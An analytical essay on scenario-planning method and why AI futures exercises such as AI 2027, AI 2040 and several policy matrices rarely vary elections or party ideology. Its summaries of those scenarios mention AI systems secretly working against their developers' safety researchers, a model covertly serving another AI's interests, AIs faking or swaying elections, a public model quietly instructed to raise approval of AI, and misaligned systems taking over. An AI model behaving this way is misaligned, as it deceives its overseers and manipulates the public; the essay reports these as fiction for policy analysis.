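# Why AI scenario exercises leave out elections and ideology

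## What a scenario exercise is, and what counts as a political variable

A scenario exercise is a structured description or simulation of possible futures, which people use to test plans rather than to predict one outcome. *What If?* (Scearce and Fulton, 2004), a guide from the consultancy Global Business Network, traces the practice to the American military, which tried after the Second World War to imagine several things its opponents might do. Herman Kahn, who had played a large part in that work, took the idea to companies in the 1960s, including the oil group Royal Dutch/Shell. Pierre Wack, a planner at Shell, made it a working method in the 1970s. Governments, charities and people who study AI have since taken it up. Exercises about advanced AI usually vary how quickly the technology improves, how hard it is to control and how the United States and China compete, but seldom who wins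 elections or what governing parties believe.

Most of these exercises concern artificial general intelligence, or AGI. A report from the research organisation RAND, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), defines AGI as systems that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level across a wide range of domains. Superintelligence is AI that far surpasses the best humans at almost every intellectual task. Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its developers intend, and alignment difficulty is how hard that turns out to be.

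### Forecasts, scenarios and games

A forecast states what will happen, or how likely it is. In *Scenarios*, his account of the Shell years, Wack (1985) described forecasts as dangerous because they are often right. Forecasters tend to assume that tomorrow will look much like today. This often works, but it fails when conditions change, which is when a company most needs the warning. He notes that in the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts put American growth for 1982 at 2.1 percent, but the economy shrank by 1.8 percent.

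A scenario is a story about how the future might unfold. Planners usually write three or four, and nobody has to believe that any of them will come true. Scearce and Fulton judge a set of scenarios by whether an organisation learns from it and acts on it. Sarma and colleagues point out that an official who hears that an event has a 20 percent chance learns little about whether a given policy would change that chance, so they propose that planners use forecasts to structure scenarios. Defence planners already prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability.

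Scenario exercises take different forms. Some authors choose two or more uncertainties, called axes, and combine their possible values into a grid of scenarios. Others write a year-by-year narrative, sometimes leading to a branch point, an event at which the story splits into alternative endings. *AI 2027*, a widely read narrative from 2025, splits over whether to slow down a dangerous AI project. In a tabletop game, participants play governments, companies or agencies, a facilitator announces events, and the players' moves shape what happens next. An election comes up in such a game only if the game's timeline reaches one or someone adds one.

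### How planners choose their axes

Classical scenario planning starts from a question and a time horizon, most often five to ten years for an organisation's strategy. Planners then list the driving forces, meaning the changes outside the organisation that could shape the answer, and sort them into those already determined and those that are uncertain.

Wack illustrates the sorting with a flood. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, flooding will reach Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days after that, and Benares two days later still. He calls such things predetermined elements, meaning events that have happened, or almost certainly will, but whose effects have yet to unfold. A predetermined element can never become an axis, because it must be the same in every scenario. Mind Tools, a management-training site, gives this rule in its summary of *The Art of the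 Long View* (1991), in which Peter Schwartz, a cofounder of Global Business Network, set out the method for a general audience. Authors who take the government of the day as given have therefore ruled out, before any ranking begins, scenarios that differ because of an election.

Planners next score each force by how much it matters to the question and how uncertain it is, and keep the two or three that score highest on both. Each of these becomes a line between two extremes. Crossing two lines gives four scenarios, and the planners try different pairs until one yields four believable and usefully different stories. *The Current state of scenario development* (2007), a review of techniques, reports that this matrix had become the default for consultants and organisations.

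Scenario exercises are limited to two or three axes because each added variable multiplies the number of combinations. Convergence Analysis, a group that studies strategy for AI risk, estimates that reasoning directly through all the combinations is feasible for at most around four to six variables. It cites one AI study whose fourteen variables had 47 possible values in total, which produced 15,116,544 scenarios. Even four scenarios were a strain for Wack's team, since writing each one out in the detail of a normal Shell plan would have almost quadrupled the work. Adding an election with two possible winners doubles the number of scenarios, so anyone who wants to include one has to say which other variable to drop.

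Planners cross the axes instead of examining each uncertainty alone because the uncertainties interact. Considered alone, a later arrival of AGI may look safer than an early one, but Convergence Analysis observes that an early arrival might be preferable if alignment proves easy. Elections could interact with other uncertainties in the same way. A change of government might matter much more when AI is advancing fast than when it is advancing slowly, and a planner who looked at elections separately would miss that.

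Wack's first attempt at scenarios already had a political variable on one axis. Working for Shell's French company, he crossed the supply of natural gas (large or small) with the future of the French oil regime (liberalised or unchanged). The regime favoured national companies and held down Shell's market share, and European Community policy might have forced France to change it. A later planning handbook published by Berrett-Koehler reproduces the grid as Wack's first two-by-two matrix. Wack thought the grid was nearly useless because combining obvious uncertainties gave the managers obvious, simplistic and conflicting strategies. He came to call such scenarios "first-generation", useful for understanding a system but not for making decisions.

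Everyone already knows that the next election is uncertain, so adding an axis from "left wins" to "right wins" improves an AI exercise only if its authors also work out what each winner would do and why that matters to a plan. Shell's planners later did something like this. By 1972 they had concluded that a disruption of the oil supply was coming, and in their main family of scenarios they varied the response to it: private enterprise, government intervention, or no solution and an energy crisis.

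Elections also fit awkwardly into the division between the determined and the uncertain because they have elements of both. An American presidential election is scheduled for November 2028, but nobody knows who will win it. In Wack's terms, the election date belongs in every scenario that runs past it, while the result is a candidate for an axis along which the scenarios differ.

### Politics on the standard checklists

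Planners use checklists to keep their first list of driving forces broad, and the common ones all include politics. APS Reform (2024) recommends STEEP (social, technological, economic, environmental and political) to Australian public servants. *The Futures Toolkit*, a manual for British officials, uses PESTLE (political, economic, social, technological, legal and regulatory, and environmental). Another variant, STEEPV, drops the legal category and adds values, which are close to ideology. Elections are an ordinary part of the political category. O'Reilly's *Confronting Your Longer-Term Futures*, a planning manual for businesses, illustrates political forces with the question of who the next president will be.

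So the absence of elections from AI scenario exercises needs an explanation. If the authors followed the classical method, they must have dropped elections at some step, either by treating the government as predetermined or by ranking it below other uncertainties. But many AI authors don't follow such a method and may never have drawn up a list of factors. *The Futures Toolkit* has relevant advice for them. It tells teams scanning for signs of change to count the items under each heading, so that they don't concentrate too much on one, and it gives technology as its example.

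APS Reform gives officials the standard advice to think beyond the current electoral cycle and to default to a ten-year horizon. It argues that people who look less than five years ahead dwell on events and known risks and neglect larger transformations. The advice is sensible as a cure for short-term thinking, but it can easily lead officials to leave elections out of their scenarios. An Australian parliament lasts about three years at most, so a ten-year horizon includes roughly three federal elections.

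### Electoral, ideological and geopolitical variables

"Politics" is too broad a term to specify what a scenario exercise includes. An electoral variable concerns who holds office and when that can change, such as election results, control of a legislature, or succession. For example, an AI scenario could vary whether the president's party loses the White House while an American company is close to building AGI.

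An ideological variable concerns what parties, leaders and voters believe about AI, regulation, markets and foreign powers, and how those beliefs divide them. A governing party might see strict safety rules for AI developers as protecting the public, or as helping foreign competitors. These beliefs can change independently of who holds office. If the parties agree about AI, an election can replace the government without changing AI policy, and a party can also change its mind between elections.

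Geopolitical variables concern relations between states, such as whether the United States and China race to build advanced AI or agree on limits. Most AI exercises include at least one. The fourteen-variable study by Kilian and colleagues is typical. Its list, as summarized by Convergence Analysis, includes race dynamics, the region that leads in AI and the international bodies in place when advanced AI arrives, but nothing about who governs any country or what a party believes.

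In a scenario exercise, "Washington" is often a unitary actor, meaning a single decision-maker with stable aims that stands in for a whole state, with no parties, courts, agencies or elections. Readers can easily overlook these omissions because a story that includes Washington and Beijing, a summit and a round of export controls seems to have dealt with politics.

Scenario planners were leaving out politics before they wrote about AI. Wack's team used Iran's oil reserves to predict what the country would do. They expected Iran to start pumping more oil than it found in the second half of the 1970s, and then to stop expanding production and push for higher prices. Wack adds that anyone in Iran's position would do the same, so the prediction doesn't depend on who ruled the country. Iranian output did fall when revolution replaced the government in 1979, but strikes and upheaval contributed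 far more than reserves did, so the fall can be read as evidence for or against the method.

Policy axes are harder to classify. The sample matrix in Scearce and Fulton crosses a strong or weak economy with more or less government. An AI exercise with an axis from loose to strict regulation would be similar. Such an axis is a political variable in the ordinary sense, but neither an electoral nor an ideological one. It describes what a state does, not the elections and beliefs that lead to it, and an exercise can use it without specifying who would introduce the policy, whether voters would accept it or how long it would outlast its sponsors.

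### Absent, fixed, narrated, varied

A variable can enter an exercise in four ways. Take the American presidential election of 2028 and a scenario that runs to 2032.

The election is *absent* if neither it nor any government it could change plays a part in the story. It is *held fixed* if the government appears and acts but keeps the same aims throughout, as though the election had made no difference. Politics can also be held fixed less visibly, as a background condition. Sarma and colleagues list political, fiscal and institutional constraints among the things decision-makers bring to a forecast. A planner who takes the political constraints as given will not ask what happens when an election loosens them.

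An election is *narrated* if the story reports a campaign and a winner. Readers learn which result the authors found likely, or which one their plot required. They do not learn how much depended on the result, because the story never shows what would have followed from the other one. A planner can read several vivid pages about a campaign and know no more about which plan to choose than if the story had left the election out.

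The election is *varied* only when the writers produce at least two versions, with different winners and different consequences. This can be done even when feelings run high. Scearce and Fulton describe how, in 1991, a group of South African politicians, activists, unionists, academics and business leaders wrote four scenarios for the end of apartheid, distinguished by who governed and what they believed about spending. In the first, negotiations broke down. In the second, a drawn-out transition left a government too weak to satisfy anyone. In the third, the African National Congress took power and spent until the economy crashed. In the fourth, the rival sides slowly made progress together.

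The scale applies to each variable separately, so one exercise can vary the race with China, narrate an election and hold party beliefs fixed. Not every variable is worth varying, because each new axis adds work. That work is justified when an uncertainty is decision-relevant, meaning that its value changes which plan is best. People who have thought about AI scenarios disagree over whether elections and ideology qualify.

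One view is that scenario exercises can leave out elections and ideology, because the pace of the technology and the rivalry between states put much the same pressure on any government. Guesses about elections would then add noise and partisan quarrels without changing the exercise's advice. Another view is that who governs and what they believe largely decides how a state responds to advanced AI, so a plan tested against only one government may fail after the next election.

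## Elections in AI 2027 and AI 2040

The two best-known AI scenarios both include the American presidential election of 2028. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows a candidate from the primaries to victory, and its sequel, *AI 2040* (AI Futures Project, 2026), makes AI the main issue of the race. But neither story branches on who wins. The endings of *AI 2027* diverge over a committee's vote about an AI system, and those of *AI 2040* over what the president does after the election.

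The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, produced both AI 2027 and AI 2040. Millions of people, including Vice President JD Vance, have read AI 2027, according to 80,000 Hours' July 2026 podcast interview with Kokotajlo, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

### One likely step at a time

Kokotajlo and his co-authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, starting in the present and repeatedly asking what would happen next until they reached an ending. Then they threw the draft away and began again, many times. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. *AI 2027* describes its goal as predictive accuracy and recommends neither ending.

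AI 2027 is a modal path, a story built by choosing the most likely next step each time. When writers who work this way come to an election, they pick the likelier winner and carry on. The method doesn't require them to go back and consider how much depended on the result. Kokotajlo and colleagues did go back once, after finishing the first ending, in which AI kills almost everyone. They wrote a more hopeful ending that starts from roughly the same premises, but they changed a decision about safety in October 2027, a year before the presidential election.

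The story follows two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up its own research, and by September 2027 it has built Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human. The company's safety researchers suspect that Agent-4 is working against them.

### The President in 2027

Domestic politics comes into the story well before that. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows its latest model to the government because it wants good relations with the executive branch, the only body that could still stop it. A footnote explains that Congress and the courts are too slow, too divided or deferential to the President, and too poorly informed to do so.

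The President then considers a memo with options ranging from business as usual to nationalising OpenBrain. He defers to his advisers, tech industry leaders who warn that nationalisation could ruin a valuable company, and only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract. By August he is more worried. People have flattered and then betrayed him throughout his career, and he wonders whether the AIs might do the same.

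Meanwhile the public has turned against the technology. In July 2027, 25 percent of Americans approve of OpenBrain and 60 percent disapprove. The White House knows this, offers job training and unemployment insurance, and concentrates on beating China. In October a whistleblower leaks the safety researchers' concerns to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and many legislators, especially in the opposition party, say that stopping AI is their top priority.

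*AI 2027* depicts a divided Washington, with rival advisers, agencies, an opposition and angry voters. But the President makes the important decisions and nobody else in government can overrule him, so a great deal depends on his character. *AI 2027* gives him no name or party and tries out only one temperament, that of a fairly cautious man who listens to his advisers.

Max Harms objects to this portrait in *Thoughts on AI 2027*, an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. Harms assumes that the President is Donald Trump, whose term runs until January 2029. He says he has no idea how Trump would handle AI, and finds the story's deferential leader "too sane/predictable". He also doubts that AI would be Trump's second priority by February 2027, though he finds that ranking plausible for the Department of Defense. Harms admires the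 scenario and thinks its darker ending is realistic, but an unpredictable president could change its plot. Such a president might do nothing, which Harms thinks plausible, or might seize the company in February, which would remove the conditions for everything that follows.

### The committee vote

After the leak, the White House and OpenBrain set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials, which has to decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4. The scenario's two endings branch from this decision. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and humans go extinct. In the slowdown ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and humans survive. Two members changing sides is enough to turn one result into the other.

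AI 2027 attributes the slowdown vote to immense public pressure and the members' own fears. But the leak and the public anger come before the branch point, so they are the same in both endings and can't explain the difference. The scenario also doesn't say which two members changed their minds. Several seats belong to government employees, so a different administration would probably have filled them with different people. An election could therefore have changed the result, although the story doesn't suggest this.

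In the race ending, China's leader offers large concessions in November 2027 in return for a pause. Most Americans want to negotiate, but OpenBrain's leaders argue against stopping while winning, and the President agrees. By December senior officials depend on Agent-5, a still more capable system that secretly serves Agent-4's interests. The economy is booming, and politics has become "friendlier and less partisan". AI 2027 says this was probably the last month in which humans could have kept control of their future.

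The next chapter opens in the middle of 2028 and the one after that covers 2029, but neither includes a campaign, a vote or an inauguration for the November 2028 election. In 2029 the American government agrees with China to end their arms build-up, but readers never learn whether it is the same government as before the election. On the scale set out earlier, the election is held fixed.

There is a good defence of leaving elections out. If Agent-5 already controls what officials know and do, it hardly matters whom voters choose. An appendix on seizures of power describes a superficial democracy in which AIs fake the elections, or sway opinion so well that they don't need to. Kokotajlo made the general point on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, saying that AI matters so much in the scenario that "the history of the world becomes the history of AI".

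However, the defence depends on the dates. The decisive events fall between February and December 2027, after the midterm elections of November 2026 and before the presidential election of 2028. The chapter on late 2026 mentions a protest of 10,000 people in Washington, but not the midterms. The authors chose 2027 because they thought it the single most likely year, though their median estimates were somewhat later. Harms, in his MIRI essay, puts the median version of the story at around 2030 or 2031. In July 2026 Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that his own median for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028, when one president would be preparing to hand over to the next. If the same crisis came a year later, it would coincide with the presidential campaign, and the race ending could less easily leave out the election.

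### The 2028 campaign in the slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds a series of more trustworthy systems, Safer-1 to Safer-4. The President uses emergency powers to close the AI projects of five competing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The Oversight Committee now consists of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the President.

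In AI 2027, the Vice President goes into the Super Tuesday primaries in March 2028 trailing badly, and most voters want AI to stop. OpenBrain's net approval, the share who approve minus the share who disapprove, is around −20 percent, up from −35 percent the previous July. The administration has pushed AI forward, but the Vice President campaigns on having prevented OpenBrain from building a dangerous superintelligence. He and his rivals all support help for people who lose their jobs, promise to be tough on OpenBrain's leaders, and say that America can beat China and stay safe.

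The committee must then decide who may use Safer-3, which could be the best campaign adviser in the world. Some members argue that a sitting government should be able to ask it which policies people want. Others reply that the same argument applies to opposing candidates. The committee gives both major parties equal access, partly from idealism and partly because someone might otherwise blow the whistle. Members can read the logs of one another's conversations with the AI, so nobody can get secret advice.

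In May the President announces that superhuman AI exists, and OpenBrain releases a smaller version of Safer-4 to the public. The public doesn't know that this version has instructions to improve how people feel about AI. The Vice President accepts his party's nomination, and both parties promise a basic income to anyone who loses their job. In July the United States and China agree on a treaty under which both will replace their AI chips with new ones that can only run treaty-abiding systems, after which the Vice President's poll numbers rise sharply.

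By September the Vice President leads by five points. At town halls, people ask him who controls the AIs, and he alludes to a group of national security experts and technocrats. His opponent wants Congress to control them instead of an unelected committee. The Vice President answers that Congress would be too slow, which mostly satisfies the public. He wins easily in November.

The campaign is fairly detailed, and the reason for the swing is believable. The scenario attributes the Vice President's recovery to the treaty, a slower arms build-up and a more open administration. It doesn't consider how much the hidden instructions in the public model helped him. A party that has spent years promoting AI would benefit if voters came to like it, even with equal access to campaign advice.

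The parties' beliefs vary much less than the polls do. The candidates agree about jobs, China and safety, and clearly disagree only about whether Congress or the committee should be in charge. Harms says in his MIRI essay that the lack of partisanship "smells like hopium", meaning false hope. He expects Trump to try for a third term, which the Constitution forbids, and to split the country by doing so. He thinks that either this would break the cooperation the slowdown depends on, or Trump would use the AIs to get himself re-elected.

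### If the Vice President had lost

Kokotajlo and colleagues never describe what would have happened if the Vice President had lost, but they give enough detail to show where events might have gone differently.

One thing at stake in the election is control of the AIs. The full committee, which includes the President and several allies, must approve any change to the document that sets out the AIs' goals and rules. The opposition candidate has few supporters on the committee and has promised to move control to Congress. If the President lost, his allies would have to help hand the most powerful technology in history to someone who had campaigned against their committee. AI 2027 takes the temptation to keep power seriously. In November 2027, some of the people in charge fantasise about taking over the world, and hold back partly because they fear that their allies would betray them. Losing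 an election would expose the same people to that temptation again, when the AIs are much stronger.

The treaty could be at risk too. Replacing the chips starts in August and takes several months, and in October the new chips are still a minority. A new president could therefore take office in January 2029 with the work unfinished, and might have campaigned against the treaty. The story doesn't mention the opponent's view of the treaty.

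On the other hand, a defeat might have changed very little, because the two parties' programmes are close. The American and Chinese AIs settled the real terms of the treaty between themselves in July, and they designed it so that breaking it would have serious consequences once enough chips were in place. A reader could reasonably conclude that the winner doesn't matter, but the scenario doesn't argue for that, and one version of the election isn't enough to establish it.

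The slowdown ending therefore gives its election only one outcome. So do the few words on the story's only other elections, which follow a coup in China around 2030. AI 2027 invited readers to write their own branches and announced plans for prizes for the best alternative scenarios, so anyone could write a version in which the opposition wins.

### Plan A and the race of 2028

*AI 2040* is a prescriptive scenario, unlike its predecessor, *AI 2027*. It shows what its authors think should happen, and the AI Futures Project calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction". The *AI 2040 Plan A thread*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists six authors, four of whom also wrote *AI 2027*. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

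Under an agreement called Plan A, the two countries locate nearly all existing AI chips, move them to data centres that both can inspect, and publish how they train their systems. AI keeps improving, but at a controlled speed. In the mid-2030s, development pauses at about the level of the best human experts while researchers and AIs work on alignment. If the agreement collapses, the parties destroy the computing hardware built since the deal began, so that a new race would not start from a more dangerous position.

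The deal follows an election in which AI is the main issue. By 2028, according to a summary by SmarterX, an AI education company, the data centres under construction cost twice the American military budget, and power is concentrating in the president and a few technology executives. Congress has passed an AI transparency law that changed little. The presidential candidates "try out increasingly dramatic ideas on the campaign trail", according to a line quoted in a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's announcement, and end up with competing plans.

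Kokotajlo explained the plans to 80,000 Hours as options open to the president after the election:

- Plan D, for "default", lets the companies race.
- Plan C slows them down a little, but only as far as America's lead over China allows.
- Plan B does the same and also tries to hold China back, for example by sabotage.
- Plan S shuts AI development down.
- Plan A is the deal with China.

In the short scenarios for Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States won't let China check whether the US is keeping its side of a bargain.

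*AI 2040* improves on *AI 2027* for anyone interested in politics, because readers can compare the consequences of several policies. Its plans also rest on different beliefs about whether America can make a safe agreement with China, so they come close to being an ideological variable. But *AI 2040* varies the president's choice and, like *AI 2027*, only narrates the election. The plans are not tied to particular parties, and the account of them doesn't show how a given result in the 2028 election would make one plan more likely than another.

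### An America that makes only good choices

Scott Alexander co-wrote the first scenario and contributed some of the text of the second. His Astral Codex Ten blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains the sequel's premise, in which America has unusual foresight and determination and "makes only good choices". Everyone else behaves naturally, and other countries will try to thwart America when they have a reason to. The president who proposes the deal is a hypothetical "wise statesman".

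Much work went into making China's agreement believable. Alexander argues that an enforced tie would suit China, which shares some of America's fears about AI and is losing the race. America's agreement is part of the premise, so it needed no such justification. The scenario therefore holds geopolitics to a standard of realism that it does not apply to elections. Alexander recognises the difficulty, at least for the later years of the story, when he asks what would give politicians the will to use AI well. The scenario's answer is that trustworthy AI forecasters will advise voters, politicians and the media, and persuade them that good policies work.

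Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the main recommendations are wishes, and that everything else is a prediction of what would happen if governments followed them. The story therefore includes some ordinary American politics. For example, a dividend pays citizens a share of the wealth AI creates, but foreigners receive less than Americans. The authors would prefer equal payments in the long run, but they judged that American politicians would not agree to them. They also avoided recommendations that amounted to asking governments to obey them forever.

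A prescriptive scenario can fairly assume that its advice is taken, since its purpose is to show where the advice leads. But that assumption does little to show whether anyone will take the advice. In a related complaint, Dave Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that a president can't simply command Congress, the courts and private companies.

The authors put the chance that Plan A or something like it happens at 5 to 20 percent, according to 80,000 Hours, and Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15 percent chance of total catastrophe even if it does. Lawfare's later podcast *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2040 Plan A* mentions that he has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan. The 5 to 20 percent range also combines several uncertainties, such as whether a willing president wins, whether that president can get the plan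 through, and whether China accepts, so it doesn't show how much depends on the election.

### What could break the deal

Kokotajlo thinks the most likely failure is that regulators mistakenly approve a dangerous AI system, probably in the early years. The second most likely is that the deal breaks down. Rising tensions might stop the two governments from agreeing, or a war over Taiwan that had nothing to do with AI might end the inspections. Each side would then suspect the other of racing and would probably start racing again itself.

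Neither of these is a change of government, although either could follow from one. A new president could appoint laxer regulators or decide that the deal favours China. This is a serious possibility because the deal starts in 2029 and has to last until about 2040, so it must survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. Whoever wins in 2028 has to leave office by January 2037, because the Constitution allows a president only two elected terms. At least one successor must therefore keep a promise that someone else made. The premise that America makes only good choices means that any winner will also choose well, so the elections make no difference to the deal.

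Alexander discusses how long such agreements last. The main nuclear arms treaties between Washington and Moscow held for decades, but tensions over Ukraine led to the suspension of the last one in 2023, and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran, he writes in Astral Codex Ten, barely lasted two years. He concludes that Plan A should achieve its aims within a decade or two, before it collapses. He doesn't mention that the Iran deal failed because of an election. The Obama administration negotiated it in 2015, and Trump campaigned against it and, as president, withdrew from it in 2018. This precedent suggests that Plan A's survival may depend less on how many years pass than on who wins the next election.

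The group's own games support the same conclusion. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the group has run about 100 tabletop exercises, about ten of which began with the United States and China already wanting something like Plan A. These went much better on average than the others. In one of them, however, the players adopted a cruder version of the plan, which limited the computing power used to develop AI but did not open the research to inspection. Few people could work with the AIs, and alignment had made little progress after a couple of years. Then a new American administration took office and "let off the brakes". AI development accelerated to superintelligence, and misaligned systems took over.

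Kokotajlo recalls that something like this happened in roughly two games. That is a small sample, and players' choices are weak evidence about real governments. The cruder plan was also partly to blame, because it had wasted the time it gained. But the slowdown lasted until the government changed, so a planner who assumed that the American government would stay the same would have missed when the slowdown failed.

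## The axes that scenario matrices and games choose

*AI 2027* and *AI 2040* both include the 2028 election, but neither explores what would have happened if the other side had won. A scenario matrix with an election as one axis would have to cover both outcomes, but the main AI matrices have no such axis. The simplest explanation is that a matrix has room for only a few axes, and questions about how capable AI becomes and whether people can control it take them all. Some planners have published the factors they considered and rejected, so readers can check this explanation.

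### Sullivan and Feldman's eight worlds

The clearest example is the matrix in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article by Jake Sullivan, a former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, a law student who has built AI systems for the US government. They argue that every confident AI policy rests on an unstated guess about the future. For example, people who want to put everything into frontier research assume that rivals will struggle to copy the results.

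Their matrix brings these guesses into the open with three questions:

- Will AI reach superintelligence, or will it stay "bounded and jagged", which means brilliant at some tasks, poor at others and eventually up against limits?
- Can rivals copy a breakthrough quickly, for instance by stealing a model or training a cheaper one to imitate it, or does catching up take chips, data and expertise that few countries have?
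- Is China racing to the frontier, or is it concentrating on using and imitating what others invent?

Two answers to each question make 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds, and the best American strategy differs among them.

| World | AI progress | Catching up | China | Main advice to Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Superintelligence | Hard | Racing | Consider a new Manhattan Project, tighten export controls, perhaps agree limits with China |
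| 2 | Superintelligence | Hard | Not racing | Manage the lead, pace development for safety, share access with allies |
| 3 | Superintelligence | Easy | Racing | Race defensively and strengthen cyber, biological and military defences |
| 4 | Superintelligence | Easy | Not racing | Decide whether to hold back or use a brief lead |
| 5 | Bounded | Hard | Racing | Fund research and industry for the long term, spread American systems early |
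| 6 | Bounded | Hard | Not racing | Concentrate on safety and on sharing the gains |
| 7 | Bounded | Easy | Racing | Finance exports of American AI, perhaps release safe versions openly |
| 8 | Bounded | Easy | Not racing | Compete on deployment, as with 5G networks |

Sullivan and Feldman tell policymakers to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the worst of the others. They also say the government should keep a plan ready for all eight worlds, while the intelligence agencies watch for movement along each axis and update the odds.

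No axis covers who governs in Washington. The article explains who sets American AI strategy in terms of companies and the state. Private laboratories decide what to build, and the government influences them through export controls, tax credits, permits and purchases. Congress appears as a slow source of money. Sullivan and Feldman also want political support at home to keep up with AI's capabilities, and they write that World Seven would need American leaders who care more about spreading American systems than about short-term profit. The article treats the election of such leaders as a requirement, although it is uncertain whether voters will choose them.

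Sullivan and Feldman concede that "more axes could be added". They suggest distinguishing beneficial from dangerous superintelligence, if superintelligence is within reach, and adding the behaviour of countries other than China. Neither addition concerns politics inside the United States.

One reason for this is that the scenario method looks only for driving forces outside the organisation that is planning. In an article addressed to Washington, that organisation is the American government, so the method leaves out the government's own politics. A serving president can reasonably plan this way for the rest of the term. But Sullivan and Feldman recommend a standing system that officials should adapt as the evidence changes, and after the 2028 election people with quite different aims could be running it.

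### What a fourth axis would cost

If Sullivan and Feldman added a fourth axis, on whether the next administration will continue the current strategy or reverse it, their eight worlds would become sixteen, and the government would need sixteen plans. To stay at eight, they would have to drop one of their three existing questions, and the advice in the table changes with each of them. They also already have another question that could replace a dropped one. They say that if superintelligence comes within reach, the possibility of limited progress will stop mattering, and the choice between beneficial and dangerous superintelligence may then become an axis.

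A shortage of space is a fair explanation for this matrix, but a weaker one for planners who discard most of their combinations. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), an exercise for British officials, describes how the office built an earlier set of scenarios in 2023 from five axes, which gave 32 combinations. The team removed combinations whose outcomes did not fit together, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. A sixth axis would have raised the starting number to 64, but the office could still have written five scenarios.

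*The future of AI*, completed in April 2025 by the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, has five scenarios with two endings each. The scenarios are based on nine yes-or-no parameters, which give 512 possible combinations. CFG judged that governments would not start an AI arms race until AI could automate AI research, so it ruled out the 128 combinations that had the arms race without the automation. A tenth parameter would have doubled the original 512 combinations to 1,024 without requiring any more scenarios.

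Adding an axis still makes these exercises harder to interpret. Five scenarios can't isolate the effects of six uncertainties, because several change at once. But lack of room doesn't explain why an exercise with nine parameters leaves out a tenth.

### An election on the first list

CFG's methods page is especially useful because it lists what its planners rejected. They began by collecting parameters that could change important decisions, such as where billions in AI investment go or what an international agreement contains. They count 25 parameters but list 22, including the American presidential election of November 2024. The planners therefore considered the election and judged it relevant to such decisions.

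The election failed the next test, which CFG calls causal independence. The planners wanted parameters near the middle of the causal chain, so they removed those they considered too far upstream or downstream. They called the next administration's policies "highly influential" but classified the election as upstream because its main effects would come through export controls, the release of open-weight models (systems whose trained parameters anyone can download), and the chance that competition with China would become a strategic race.

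CFG treated public backlash the same way. It defined backlash as more than 70 percent of American, European and Chinese citizens wanting to shut down AI progress completely, and reasoned that the effects would show up in whether companies kept building larger models and whether governments signed a safety agreement.

The nine survivors cover:

- AI agents that can do routine office tasks
- automated AI research
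- guardrails against misuse
- alignment methods that still work when humans can't judge the AI's output
- a narrow American lead over China
- a clear front-runner among developers
- powerful open-weight models
- an escalating rivalry between the United States and China
- a multilateral safety agreement

This filter is sensible because a planner who already knows whether the rivalry has escalated and whether open-weight models are available may learn nothing more from knowing which president brought this about. Including both the election and its effects would then count the same uncertainty twice.

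However, an upstream cause also determines which effects occur together. For example, a permissive president might make two of the nine parameters, a narrow American lead and powerful open-weight models, more likely by relaxing export controls and leaving open releases alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each parameter has an 80 percent chance under a permissive president and a 20 percent chance under a strict one, and that either president is equally likely to win. Each parameter then has a 50 percent chance overall, so a planner who treats them as independent will put the chance of both at 25 percent. If nothing else links them, the correct figure is 34 percent, the average of 64 percent under the permissive president and 4 percent under the strict one. CFG gave its scenarios no probabilities, but it discarded combinations after judging whether pairs and triplets of parameters were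 plausible, and such judgements go wrong if planners overlook a shared cause.

CFG also applied the filter unevenly. Its planners held that an arms race depends on automated research, yet kept both. They wrote that misuse of AI could affect the chance of an arms race or a treaty, and kept all three. They evidently accepted some causal links among the core parameters, so dropping the election was a judgement rather than a requirement of the method.

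Timing may have made the judgement easier, because the 2024 US presidential election was decided partway through the project, which ran from August 2024 to April 2025. CFG updated the text to reflect Donald Trump's re-election campaign and new Chinese models such as DeepSeek. But its scenarios run as late as 2032, and the 22 listed parameters don't include the 2028 election, whose result nobody could predict in April 2025.

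One of CFG's endings, "Decentralised mayhem", does mention an election. A research collective breaks the safeguards on an open-weight model, uncensored versions spread online, and a wave of cyberattacks follows. Around the end of 2028, a newly elected American president vows to stamp out AI-based crime. CFG doesn't say who lost or what the loser would have done, so it narrates the election but doesn't vary its outcome. Elections also appear in CFG's definition of large-scale misuse, but only as something AI can damage, since the definition includes AI persuasion that changes election outcomes by more than 3 percent.

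### British scenarios with populists but no new government

The Government Office for Science updated its scenarios in June 2026. They now use six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5: capability, distribution and model access, security, adoption, labour displacement and global cooperation. The office deliberately left out any policy intervention by the British government so that officials can add and test their own. This makes sense for that purpose, because a plan to solve a problem is hard to test in a scenario where ministers have already solved it.

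Public opinion, which does vary from one scenario to the next, is the closest any of these exercises comes to varying domestic politics:

- In "Slow Burn", where AI progress slows, populist parties campaign against AI and deter some organisations from using it.
- In "Augmented Growth", better public services make trust in AI reasonably high.
- In "Transformation Economy", unemployment reaches recession levels, populists campaign against AI, and AI becomes the decisive political issue.
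- In "Take-Off", there are mass protests.

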